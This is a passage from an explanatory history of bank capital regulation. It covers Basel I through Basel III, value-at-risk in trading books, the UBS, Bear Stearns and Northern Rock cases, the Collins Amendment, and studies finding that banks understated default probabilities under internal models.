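| | End of 2006 | August 2007 | September 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union and Switzerland | Basel I | Basel I or, for early movers, Basel II without the advanced approach for company loans | Basel II, with the advanced approach open since January |
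| Japan | Basel I | Basel II since the end of March, without the advanced approach | Basel II, with the advanced approach open since the end of March |
| Canada | Basel I | Basel I | Basel II since November 2007 |
| Australia | Basel I | Basel I | Basel II since January |
| Large US commercial banks | Basel I and a leverage ratio | No change | No change |
| Five large US investment banks | A separate programme that used the firms' models | No change | No change until the programme closed on 26 September |

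Most major banks moved to Basel II in 2008, according to *Simpler Capital Requirements Versus Risk-Based* (Jackson, 2016). The move was gradual because supervisors had to approve each model after a trial period, and some banks switched years later. American regulators gave their first approvals in February 2014, according to *Basel's Evolution* (Carr, Bailey and Wong, 2016), and Bank of America and Wells Fargo had to wait until 2015.

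Where Basel II did apply, the transitional floors limited its effect. A European bank that adopted the IRB approach in 2007 still had to hold at least 95% of the capital that Basel I required that year, and 90% in 2008.

*The Sub-prime Crisis*, the paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia conference, argues that Basel II affected banks before it took effect. When it was published in 2004, banks learned that mortgages would soon need much less capital, and on this account they moved mortgages off their balance sheets in the meantime to get the benefit early. This is possible, but banks had been using securitisation to save capital under Basel I since the 1990s. A bank that expects a lower requirement on the mortgages it keeps also has less reason to go on selling them once the new rules arrive. The growth of securitisation alone can't show how much of it Basel II caused.

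The capital that large banks needed for each euro of assets had already been falling for years under the old rules. Carr and colleagues calculated the average risk weight of Europe's largest banks by dividing their risk-weighted assets by their total assets. It fell from 45.0% in 1998 to 33.1% in 2007, and then to 28.9% in 2008, when the first of these banks switched to the IRB approach. About three-quarters of the fall came before the switch. From 2009 to 2014 the average stayed between 30% and 34%.

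Carr and colleagues wrote for the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks that was then opposing new limits on models. They concluded that blaming internal models for the build-up to the crisis was a mistake. Their figures support this conclusion for credit risk models. But banks had used internal models for their trading books since the late 1990s, and the figures for risk-weighted assets include those books.

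### Trading books and value at risk

A bank's banking book holds loans it means to keep, and its trading book holds positions it means to sell. The 1996 rules allowed lower capital for the trading book, on the view that a bank could sell these positions quickly if prices fell. According to Jackson, the rules failed to keep out assets that were hard to sell. American banks held large amounts of loans awaiting securitisation in their trading books, and banks around the world put securitised debt there that hardly anyone traded.

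Suppose a bank buys $1 billion of top-rated mortgage securities whose prices have barely moved for a year. If it holds them in the banking book at a risk weight of 100%, it needs $80 million of capital. In the trading book, the charge depends on the bank's own model. If the model puts the one-day VaR at 0.05% of the securities' value, or $0.5 million, the ten-day figure is about $1.6 million, and the charge is three times that, or $4.7 million. The model may describe last year's prices accurately and still be useless here, because the danger is that buyers disappear.

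UBS, the largest Swiss bank, is the best-documented case. By the middle of 2008 it had written down $42.8 billion, mostly on securities linked to American mortgages. Its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, made the bank investigate itself using a detailed questionnaire, and UBS published a summary for its shareholders in April 2008. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal audit department wrote the report with help from outside lawyers and accountants. The Commission also made its own inquiries, and its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed UBS's conclusions in all relevant respects.

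About half of the write-downs, $21.7 billion, came from a single type of asset, the super senior tranche of a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). To make a CDO, a bank pools securities, in this case mostly mortgage-backed ones, and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, that are ranked by priority. The super senior tranche is paid first and bears losses last. The rating agencies gave it their top grade, AAA. It paid very little interest, so outside investors did not want it, and UBS's CDO desk kept the super senior tranches of the CDOs it put together. UBS held $50 billion of them just before the crisis.

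The desk could make money on such a low return because UBS lent to all its businesses at the same favourable internal rate, whatever they did with the money. The bank had bought protection on many of the positions. Some of it came from specialist bond insurers, whose risk of failing rose as the CDOs lost value. Other contracts covered only the first 2 to 4% of losses. UBS nevertheless treated these positions as fully hedged and left them out of its risk reports. It regarded the super senior holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to the measured risk, and they needed very little regulatory capital. The Commission said this was in line with international practice.

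At Basel I's ordinary weight of 100%, the $50 billion would have needed $4 billion of capital. The VaR model removed most of that requirement, but even the full $4 billion would have covered less than a fifth of the loss, so the model can't account for the whole shortfall. Still, a $4 billion requirement would have made the business much less attractive, because UBS was earning a thin margin on a huge position.

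Martin Hellwig had worried in 1996 that banks would design their models to reduce their capital requirements. The Commission found no sign that anyone at UBS had done this or had deliberately ignored the risk. The desk kept adding super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, and its managers were thinking of asking for higher limits, which suggests that they believed the bank's figures. UBS also used VaR to manage its business, a condition that Charles Freeland had considered more important than the statistics. As a result, the same mistake lowered the capital requirement and misled the management.

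Other checks failed for similar reasons. UBS ran stress tests, but its staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The bank also set no limit on the face value of its positions, which would have limited losses even if the model was wrong. It held other AAA securities as a liquidity reserve, expecting to sell them within a month if needed, and had to write them down by $2 billion.

The Commission wrote that no one could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold. As UBS's supervisor, it had failed to see the crisis coming itself, so it had a reason to take this view. Some of UBS's competitors began cutting their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news article on the shareholder report, describes the bank's mortgage and CDO teams asking for higher risk limits in 2007 while its own analysts were warning about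 subprime. The Commission confirmed that those analysts had published plenty of bad news about the mortgages, but said they had not expected AAA securities to suffer.

A longer price history would have helped only a little. The 1996 rules required just one year of data, so VaR shrank in calm periods. After the crisis, regulators added a VaR based on a period of stress as part of Basel 2.5. Jackson reports that VaR estimates rose after this correction but remained a small part of banks' total requirement. This suggests that banks' ability to put hard-to-sell assets under the trading rules at all mattered more.

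### The SEC's programme for investment banks

Basel I did not bind the five big American investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) because they were not commercial banks. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, opened a voluntary programme for them based on their own models and called them consolidated supervised entities. They joined partly because of European law. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains that membership allowed their European operations to avoid oversight by the European Union.

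The programme changed the rules for each group's broker-dealer, the subsidiary that trades securities and holds customers' accounts, and for its parent company. Under the SEC's net capital rule, a broker-dealer subtracted a fixed percentage of each security's value, called a haircut, from its capital, and the remainder had to exceed a minimum. Broker-dealers in the programme could calculate these deductions with VaR and other models instead, and the SEC expected the deductions to shrink. In return, the parent company accepted SEC supervision and reported a capital ratio for the whole group, calculated along Basel lines, which the SEC expected to stay above 10%. The SEC had previously set no group-wide capital requirement for the parent companies.

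From the autumn of 2008, many accounts of the crisis included the legally incorrect claim that the SEC had abolished a rule limiting investment banks' debts to 12 times their capital, and that this let them borrow 30 times or more. The claim seems to come from the older version of the net capital rule, which limited certain debts of a broker-dealer to 15 times its net capital and required it to warn the SEC when it reached 12 times. That limit applied only to the broker-dealer, while the figure of 30 is based on the debts of the whole group. The limit also left out much of the secured borrowing that pays for a trading business. Since 1975, broker-dealers had been able to choose another test, which required net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them. The large firms had chosen that test long before 2004, and the new programme did not change the 12 or 15 times figure.

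*Leverage Across Firms, Banks and Countries* (Kalemli-Ozcan, Sorensen and Yesiltas, 2012) found that leverage rose at investment banks before the crisis but not visibly at the typical commercial bank. Investment banks' leverage did rise after 2004, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that some of the five had been about as highly leveraged in 1998, under the old rules, as they were in 2006. The programme may still have contributed to the rise, since smaller deductions at the broker-dealer left the group with capital to use elsewhere. The SEC also set no limit on the group's leverage, so the only group-wide capital standard depended on risk weights.

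The main evidence on how the SEC ran the programme is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The Inspector General found that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements until it nearly collapsed in March 2008, although its assets were about 33 times its equity. Equity was therefore about 3% of assets, which is enough to pass a 10% risk-weighted capital test if the average risk weight is 30% or less. SEC staff had seen the firm's concentration in mortgage securities, high leverage and weak risk management, but did not make it reduce these risks.

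Bear Stearns ran out of cash while it still had measured capital. Its reserves fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days as lenders and customers withdrew, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. Higher capital might have reassured the lenders, who had good reason to doubt the value of its mortgage securities, but the case does not show how much would have been enough.

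When Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme, he said that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that firms' freedom to leave whenever they liked had weakened the supervisors' authority. This is a fair point, but it only partly fits the Inspector General's findings, since staff who do not act on the problems they see may do the same under a compulsory scheme. By then the programme had almost no firms left to supervise. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* recounts that Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies.

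### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, was one of the few banks to get approval for its credit models before the crisis. On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, allowed it to use the IRB approach. Northern Rock reported that its risk-weighted assets were 44% lower under the new formula than under Basel I. Most of the difference came from home mortgages, whose average risk weight dropped from 50% to about 15%. With required capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, the capital for a £100,000 mortgage fell from £4,000 to about £1,200. On 25 July the bank announced an interim dividend 30.3% higher than the year before, because it expected to have spare capital for several years.

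Seven weeks later it had to ask the Bank of England for an emergency loan. The BBC reported the request on the evening of 13 September, and the next morning customers queued outside the branches to take out their savings. The queues ended after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The timing and the amounts suggest that Northern Rock's model did little to weaken the bank, even though this looks like the clearest case of a model doing so. The 95% floor still applied in 2007, so Northern Rock expected to get most of the 44% reduction later. The dividend would have cost £59 million, a tiny sum for a bank with more than £100 billion of assets, and Northern Rock cancelled it in September. The bank collapsed because it relied for funding on selling securitised mortgages and borrowing from other institutions, and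 both sources dried up in August. According to Jackson, about 40% of the loans on its balance sheet belonged to Granite, its securitisation vehicle.

The approval matters more as evidence about supervision. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FSA for letting Northern Rock weaken its balance sheet when the FSA was itself concerned about liquidity problems that could affect the financial sector. The IRB formula covers losses from borrowers who default, but not the risk that a bank's own lenders will refuse to renew their loans. So even if Northern Rock's mortgages were as safe as it believed, their low risk weight was not evidence that the bank could spare the capital.

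### What capital ratios predicted

The most influential test of risk-weighted capital came from Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, in a 2012 speech called *The Dog and the Frisbee*. Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, all with more than $100 billion of assets, they compared those that failed in the crisis with those that survived. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at the end of 2006 did not distinguish the two groups, but the leverage ratio was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed. Haldane used the result to argue for simpler rules, and many readers took it as a verdict on banks' internal models.

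Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, repeated the exercise with 116 banks from 25 countries, of which 42 failed. They counted a bank as failed if it would probably have collapsed without heavy government support, which involved some judgement.

| Median at the end of 2006 | Banks that failed | Banks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% |
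| Risk-weighted capital ratio (Basel I) | 7.89% | 8.34% |
| Borrowing from other institutions and markets | $264 billion | $122 billion |

For each measure, they then looked for the cut-off that best separated the two groups. The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15%, and the share of failed banks below it was about 40 percentage points higher than the share of surviving banks. For the risk-weighted ratio, the gap at the best cut-off was only about 22 points. They chose the cut-offs knowing which banks had failed, so a supervisor in 2006 would have done worse. The amount a bank borrowed from other institutions and markets was as good a signal as leverage, which is consistent with what happened at Northern Rock. UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, although its stock market value was high relative to its risk-weighted assets.

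The result depends on which banks are in the sample. Haldane and Madouros found that among some 8,500 American banks with insured deposits, nearly all of them much smaller, the risk-weighted ratio was instead the better predictor. Jackson describes a similar split in a 2010 study of bank shares by Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche. Among 381 banks, those with higher risk-weighted ratios before the crisis had somewhat better share returns during it, while the leverage ratio made no significant difference. Among the 91 largest, only the leverage ratio made a significant difference.

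One possible reason is that small banks mostly hold ordinary loans and have fewer ways of exploiting the rules. Another is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. Aikman and colleagues found that leverage was also a weaker signal for the American banks in their own sample, and thought the rule might explain this. If every bank has to stay above 4%, supervisors can't identify a weak bank by seeing its ratio fall to 2%, and have to look for other signs.

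Jackson, who had led the Basel Committee's 1999 study of how banks got round Basel I, asked why a ratio based on crude weights did so much worse than plain leverage. She reran the test on 82 large banks, 24 of which failed, leaving out state-owned banks and American broker-dealers. Leverage again predicted failure, but the Basel I ratio did not. When she measured capital against loans only, she found no significant link to failure. She concluded that the assets in the trading books explained the original result.

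The explanation is plausible, and UBS fits it well. But Jackson tested it only indirectly, because she did not measure the trading books themselves. Also, 24 failures are too few to rule out a modest effect from the loans. The link with leverage stopped being significant once she controlled for bank size, so it may partly reflect that bigger banks were more likely to fail.

None of these comparisons can show whether the IRB approach worked. Nearly all the ratios for the end of 2006 used Basel I weights, and Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't assess Basel II. The only internal models that could have affected many banks' ratios were those for the trading books. If Jackson is right about the trading books, the results are evidence against the 1996 rules, though they can't distinguish a bad VaR estimate from a bad decision about which assets VaR should cover. The results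 do count against Basel I's weights as a measure of risk, and so does the work of Vallascas and Hagendorff, who compared large banks' capital requirements between 2000 and 2010 with the riskiness of their assets as implied by share prices. Even when a bank's risk nearly tripled, its requirement rose by only 0.78 percentage points.

Aikman and colleagues tested the IRB approach by simulating a typical large British bank's corporate loans. The simulated bank estimated its PDs from the last five years of defaults, and they left out the 0.03% minimum PD to test the model by itself. Under the IRB approach, losses exceeded capital in about 1% of years, ten times as often as the formula is designed to allow. They never did under Basel I or the standardised approach. Part of the difference arose because the IRB bank held only about two-thirds as much capital on average, but the standardised approach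 still did better after they rescaled its weights to require the same average capital.

A few quiet years lowered the simulated bank's estimates of the probability of default (PD) just before a wave of defaults. With about 20 years of data, the bank met the intended standard, and setting minimum PDs at half the historical average also helped a great deal. The simulation assumes that banks do not change their lending in response to the rules. This favours Basel I, because its flat risk weights had rewarded banks for choosing riskier borrowers.

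## The first repairs after the crisis, 2009–2011

Regulators began with the trading book, where most banks had lost much more than the capital the rules had required. In July 2009 the Basel Committee approved changes that bankers came to call Basel 2.5. In 2010 it agreed on Basel III, which required more capital of better quality and added a leverage ratio. Both reforms left banks' own models in use. The United States limited the models' effect more strictly than other countries did, through a law Congress passed in July 2010.

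### Basel 2.5

Supervisors had seen part of the trading-book problem before the crisis. In 2005 the Basel Committee and an international association of securities regulators agreed on an extra capital charge for the risk that a bond's issuer defaults, which VaR did not reflect. They were still working out the details when the crisis began. A charge for defaults alone would have been too narrow, because according to the Committee's *Guidelines for computing capital for incremental risk in the trading book* (2009), the large trading losses came mostly from downgrades, falling prices for risky debt and the disappearance of buyers, not from defaults.

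The resulting incremental risk charge covers defaults and downgrades of bonds and other credit products that are not securitisations. A bank estimates the loss it should exceed only once in a thousand years, the same standard as in the IRB formula. Because the industry had no standard method for this estimate, the Basel Committee gave banks general principles rather than a formula and told them to build their own models. These models can hardly be backtested, because each year provides only one result to compare with a once-in-a-thousand-years estimate.

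The second change dealt with VaR's tendency to shrink in calm markets. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) introduced stressed VaR, which applies price data from a bad year to the bank's current positions. The bank picks twelve months of severe financial stress that are relevant to its portfolio, such as a period in 2007 and 2008, and its supervisor has to approve the choice. The bank then adds the two measures together:

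capital charge = the larger of (yesterday's VaR) and (*m* × average VaR over the last 60 trading days) + the larger of (latest stressed VaR) and (*s* × average stressed VaR over the last 60 trading days), where *m* and *s* are each at least 3

The trading desk in the first example had a ten-day VaR of $1.26 million and a charge of $3.8 million. If its stressed VaR is 2.6 times its ordinary VaR, the average in the Committee's impact study, the stressed part of the charge adds $9.9 million, for a total of $13.7 million. The stressed part does not shrink when markets are calm, as long as the positions stay the same. But the bank's own model produces both parts. If the model treats a position as fully hedged, as UBS's did with many of its mortgage securities, using prices from a bad year may make little difference to the charge.

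Under the third change, banks could no longer rely on their models alone to set capital for most securitisations. A bank could still include them in its VaR, but it also had to hold capital set by a regulator's table. The charges were higher for resecuritisations, which are securitisations of other securitisations, such as the CDOs on which UBS lost heavily. For a bank on the standardised approach to credit risk, an AAA position needed capital of 1.6% of its value for an ordinary securitisation and 3.2% for a resecuritisation. For a bank on the IRB approach, a senior AAA resecuritisation needed 1.6%.

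At those rates, UBS would have needed $0.8 billion or $1.6 billion of capital for its $50 billion of super senior tranches, before any allowance for hedges. Either amount is much more than VaR required, but less than the $4 billion under Basel I's ordinary weight and a small fraction of the $21.7 billion the bank lost on them. The table relied on the same rating agencies that had given these tranches their top rating. Its charges became severe only after a downgrade. Under the standardised approach, a resecuritisation rated BB carried a 52% charge, and a bank had to deduct the whole of any lower-rated position from its capital. The Committee also told banks to do their own credit analysis of rated securitisations.

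If their supervisor agreed, banks could use their own models for one exempted group of securitisations: tranches linked to pools of company debt and traded in markets with regular buyers and sellers. The Basel Committee's *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010) added a floor of 8% of the standardised charge, so banks using models could still reduce that charge by up to 92%.

The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009) estimated the effect of the new rules with data from 43 banks in ten countries. Because the crisis had already raised banks' VaR, the study used VaR from a calmer period, such as the end of 2006, as the baseline for each bank that reported it.

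| Change in required capital | Average bank | Median bank |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk: stressed VaR | +110.8% | +63.2% |
| Market risk: incremental risk charge | +102.7% | +60.4% |
| Market risk: resecuritisations | +92.7% | +1.8% |
| Market risk: total | +223.7% | +102.0% |
| All risks: total | +11.5% | +3.2% |

The parts do not add up to the totals because different banks reported on each one. An increase of 223.7% would raise the average requirement for market risk to about 3.2 times its old level. The June 2010 estimate for large international banks, which followed further changes to the rules, was "three to four times" the old level. The effect varied widely between banks, mostly according to what they traded. One bank's requirement would fall by a fifth, and another's would rise to twelve times its old level.

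Capital for market risk had made up only 7.3% of the average bank's total requirement, so even tripling it raised the total by about a ninth, as the last row of the table shows, and by much less at the median bank. The study probably understated the increase, since only 25 banks could estimate the incremental risk charge and the study counted missing answers as zero. The Committee first wanted the rules in force by the end of 2010 and then allowed another year.

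### More capital, and a narrower definition

Basel III addressed the quality of banks' capital. Under the old rules, only half of the minimum Tier 1 capital had to be common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits. The rest could be hybrid instruments that were partly debt. The crisis showed that losses come out of retained profits first, so the hybrids did little to keep a bank in business.

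The Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) records the agreement of 12 September 2010. It raised the minimum for common equity from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a conservation buffer of 2.5%, also in common equity. For the bank in the first example, with $520 million of risk-weighted assets, the change looks like this:

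| | Old minimum | Basel III minimum | Basel III with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 2%, or $10.4m | 4.5%, or $23.4m | 7%, or $36.4m |
| Tier 1 capital | 4%, or $20.8m | 6%, or $31.2m | 8.5%, or $44.2m |
| Total capital | 8%, or $41.6m | 8%, or $41.6m | 10.5%, or $54.6m |

The total minimum stayed at 8%, so the main change is in the first row. The real increase was larger than the change in percentages, because banks now had to deduct more from their common equity before comparing it with the minimum. For instance, the new rules limited how much of its deferred tax assets a bank could count. These are future tax savings that it can mostly use only if it makes a profit. The rules also phased out hybrids that gave the bank an incentive to repay them, and abolished a third tier of capital that could cover only market risk.

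A bank may use its buffer in bad times, but it then has to keep more of its profits. If its common equity ratio falls to 5.5%, for example, it can spend at most 20% of its earnings on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The Committee had seen banks keep making large payouts early in the crisis because each feared that a cut would look like weakness. A rule that applies to every bank removes some of that stigma. Each country can raise the buffer by up to 2.5 percentage points when lending is growing dangerously fast.

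The new minimums took effect between 2013 and 2015, and the buffer reached its full size only in January 2019. The Committee feared that a faster schedule would make banks cut lending while economies were still recovering.

Basel III also introduced liquidity rules to address the kind of run that Northern Rock and Bear Stearns suffered. One rule requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

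### The leverage ratio

All the percentages in the table above apply to risk-weighted assets, so a bank's models could still lower its requirement in dollars. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) therefore added a leverage ratio, partly as a safeguard against "model risk and measurement error":

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposures ≥ 3%

Exposures include all assets on the balance sheet, with no reduction for collateral or guarantees. They also include an amount for derivatives and promises to lend. An undrawn credit line counts in full, or at 10% if the bank can cancel it at any time without notice.

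Suppose the same bank, with its $1,000 million of assets, has no undrawn credit lines or derivatives. Its cash, government bonds and loans to other banks add $20 million to risk-weighted assets in every column below. Only the weights on its $400 million of mortgages and $300 million of company loans change:

| | Basel I weights | Cautious models | Optimistic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on mortgages | 50% | 25% | 15% |
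| Weight on company loans | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Risk-weighted assets | $520m | $360m | $260m |
| Average risk weight | 52% | 36% | 26% |
| Tier 1 capital at 8.5% | $44.2m | $30.6m | $22.1m |
| Tier 1 capital under the 3% leverage ratio | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| Capital the bank needs | $44.2m | $30.6m | $30m |

The leverage ratio sets the capital requirement when the average risk weight is below about 35%, because 8.5% of that weight is then less than 3%. With the optimistic models, the bank needs $30 million instead of $22.1 million, and even more optimistic models would not reduce that amount. Without the buffer, the Tier 1 minimum is 6% and the threshold is an average risk weight of 50%.

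A binding leverage ratio also brings back the old incentive to take more risk. With the optimistic models, the bank could sell $100 million of government bonds and lend the money to companies at a 60% weight. Its risk-weighted assets would rise to $320 million and its risk-based requirement to $27.2 million, still below the $30 million required by the leverage ratio. The bank would earn more without needing more capital. Supporters of a low leverage ratio therefore want it to bind rarely. American regulators made the same argument when they cut leverage requirements for the largest banks in 2025–2026.

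The 3% minimum leverage ratio would have been a weak test for many of the banks that failed, even though Basel III's stricter definition of capital and broader definition of exposures made it more demanding than 3% would have been in 2006. It allowed a bank to have assets of 33 times its capital, roughly Bear Stearns's level before it collapsed. The median failed bank in Aikman and colleagues' sample had a ratio of 3.46%, above the new minimum. The requirement was also not yet binding. The Committee planned to test the ratio from 2013, have banks publish it from 2015 and make it a minimum requirement in 2018.

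### The Collins Amendment

The United States already had a leverage ratio, and in July 2010 Congress added a floor under the risk-based capital requirement. The floor is in section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the crisis. The FDIC's *Key Aspects of the Proposed Rule on Advanced Capital Adequacy Framework* (2011) notes that section 171 is better known as the Collins Amendment, after Senator Susan Collins of Maine.

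The statute bars regulators from setting a large bank's capital requirement below the "generally applicable" one, which covers insured banks of every size. They also may not set the large bank's requirement below the level that applied to insured banks on 21 July 2010, so they cannot avoid the first limit by relaxing the rules for everyone. Both limits apply to the leverage ratio as well as to risk-weighted capital.

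The regulators carried this out in June 2011 with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2011). It replaced the temporary floors in the American version of Basel II with a permanent floor of 100% of the general requirement. Every quarter, a bank on the advanced approaches must calculate its capital ratios both with its own models and under the general rules, and use the lower ratio.

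If the example bank has $50 million of capital, its ratio is 19.2% with the optimistic models and 9.6% under the general rules, so the bank has to use 9.6%. Its models can raise its requirement but never lower it. This rule is much stricter than the 72.5% output floor that the Basel Committee agreed on in 2017.

The Collins Amendment took away a reduction in required capital that large banks had spent years preparing for but had not yet received. No American bank had to raise capital because of the amendment, since all of them were still using the general rules in 2011.

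Elsewhere the Basel I floors remained in a weaker form. In July 2009 the Basel Committee (2009) agreed to keep them after the end of that year, when they could have expired. The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 set a floor of 80% of the Basel I requirement until the end of 2017, so a European bank's models could still lower its capital requirement by up to a fifth from the Basel I level.

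### Why internal models survived

The Committee built Basel III on Basel II's three pillars and left the IRB approach almost unchanged. One change raised the correlation in the formula for loans to large financial institutions, which had proved more likely than other companies to fail together. Banks still estimated their own PDs and, under the advanced approach, their own LGDs.

The Basel Committee also did not correct the tendency of PD estimates to fall after a few good years. European supervisors had suggested using PDs from a downturn, and Britain's FSA had proposed scaling each bank's estimates to an average over the whole economic cycle. The Committee reviewed both ideas but promised only to collect data and to consider further measures if capital requirements moved too much with the cycle.

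Defenders of models argued first that capital should follow risk. Hinterschweiger and colleagues give an example from 1930, when British and German banks had similar ratios of capital to total assets. British banks held more liquid assets, and when those are given a weight of zero, the British banks were almost a quarter better capitalised. Germany had a banking crisis the next year and Britain did not. This is a good argument for risk weights, but the example uses only weights of 0% and 100% and doesn't support using a bank's own estimates.

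A finer measure can even be less accurate. Hinterschweiger and colleagues explain this with a standard result from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, and variance is how widely they scatter. Suppose a loan really needs capital of 6%. A flat rule of 8% is always wrong by two percentage points, so its average squared error is 4. A model that is right on average, but whose estimates typically miss by three points in either direction, has an average squared error of 9. If better data cut the typical miss to one point, the model's average squared error would fall to 1, and it would be more accurate than the flat rule. The case for models therefore depends on the data, and banks have the least data on their safest borrowers. A bank that tends to pick the lower of two defensible estimates also biases its estimates downward.

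The fear that arbitrage would return was better founded, because banks had exploited the flat weights of Basel I in the 1990s. Hinterschweiger and colleagues later found evidence that Basel II had made British banks less inclined towards riskier mortgages. They favoured using several measures together, arguing that banks can get round any single risk-based measure and that any simple measure rewards risk-taking.

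Large American banks made a more practical complaint when regulators asked for comments on the Collins floor. They had spent heavily on systems for the advanced approaches, and a permanent floor meant they would get no reduction in capital in return. According to the Federal Register, they also warned that the floor would push banks towards riskier assets and help their foreign competitors. Their spending gave them a reason to want the models kept, but it was not evidence that the models worked. An association of small banks and a group campaigning for financial reform argued that large banks should not determine their own requirements at all, because they could use their models to reduce their capital and undercut smaller rivals.

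The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig made the most far-reaching criticism. In 1996 Hellwig had seen no reasonable alternative to risk models. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the two called for equity of at least 20 to 30% of total assets, seven to ten times the Basel leverage ratio.

Bankers often speak as if capital were money that a bank must set aside, but a bank can lend shareholders' money just as it lends deposits. Bankers also call equity expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. But Admati and Hellwig reply that shareholders demand this return partly because the bank has borrowed so much. Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of assets and pays 4% on its debt:

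| | Equity of $30m | Equity of $250m |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on debt | $38.8m | $30m |
| Return on equity if the assets earn $44m | +17% | +5.6% |
| Return on equity if the assets earn $10m | −96% | −8% |

The bank with less equity pays its shareholders three times as much in a normal year and nearly wipes them out in a bad one. Investors in the safer bank should accept a lower return, so its total cost of funding rises much less than one would expect from the first row of returns. Debt keeps some advantage because interest reduces a company's tax bill, and because lenders charge a large bank less if they expect the government to rescue it. But those savings come at taxpayers' expense, so Admati and Hellwig did not count losing them as a cost to society of requiring more equity.

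Bankers objected that a much higher capital requirement would make them lend less. This is a serious worry during the transition, because a bank can raise its capital ratio by shrinking or by finding new equity, and investors may take years to accept lower returns. Admati and Hellwig proposed that regulators stop banks from paying dividends until they had built up enough equity from profits. Lending could also move to firms outside the banking rules, which a higher requirement for banks would not prevent.

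However high it is set, a flat ratio gives banks a reason to hold riskier assets, but with equity of 25% the shareholders bear far more of the losses and have less to gain from a gamble. The accuracy of the bank's models also matters less. If the models miss $40 million of losses on $1,000 million of assets, a bank with $30 million of equity is insolvent, while one with $250 million still has $210 million.

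## Studies of whether banks understated their risks, 2012–2022

Under Basel III, a large bank's capital requirement still depended on its own estimates of risk. By 2012 banks had used this approach for several years, and economists could start to compare those estimates with what later happened to the loans. Central banks had the necessary records because they collect data on individual loans from the banks they supervise.

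A bank's risk weights can be lower for reasons other than understated risk. The Basel Committee intended part of any fall, because it wanted safe loans to need less capital. Banks may also have responded by making safer loans, which would have reduced the actual risk. A third possibility is shading, which means picking the defensible estimate that gives the lowest capital requirement. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a bank's published accounts look much the same in all three cases.

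### Two loans to the same firm

The most careful test, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), used loan records from the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, its supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, often waiting until a bank had collected more data. Each bank had to decide several years ahead the order in which its portfolios would move to the model-based approach. It had to move each portfolio as a whole and could not move it back.

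For several years, therefore, the same bank had some company loans under the IRB approach and others under the standardised approach, which mostly meant a flat risk weight of 100%. The bank estimated PDs for both groups, but they affected its capital requirement only for the IRB loans.

The IRB loans had lower reported PDs and risk weights, yet more of them defaulted and the banks lost more money on them. The PDs that banks used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rates. A company loan with a reported PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years has a risk weight of 92%. The weight should be 106% if the true PD is 1.5%, and 115% if it is 2%. The bank would then hold 13 to 20% less capital than the formula is meant to require.

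The portfolios differed to begin with, but in a way that makes the result more striking. Banks started with the portfolios they knew best and had the most data on, so the first models to win approval should have been the most accurate.

Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same firm in the same year. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two large banks. One bank holds its loan in a portfolio that has already moved to the IRB approach, and the other holds its loan in a portfolio still waiting for approval. The banks may expect different losses if the firm defaults, because they hold different collateral, but their estimates of the chance that it will default within a year should be about the same. Behn and colleagues found that the reported PD was systematically lower for loans in IRB portfolios, where it determined the capital requirement. They still found this after controlling for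 anything that affected all of one bank's loans in a given year, such as a general change in its caution.

The gap varied roughly as one would expect if banks were trying to save capital. Underestimation was much larger for loans with low PDs, where a small cut in the PD saves the most capital. The mismatch between risk weights and losses was also worse under the advanced approach, where the bank supplies more of the inputs. The underestimation appeared in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so an unexpected recession can't explain it.

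The final version of *The limits of model-based regulation* appeared in the *Journal of Finance* seven years later. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) still conclude that banks systematically underreported risk, and they add that banks with more to gain underreported it more. The range of 0.5 to 1 point comes from the 2015 draft.

### Error or knowledge

The interest rates give reason to suspect that the low PDs reflected more than bad models. Banks charged higher rates on the IRB loans than on the others, and this too was true of loans to the same firm.

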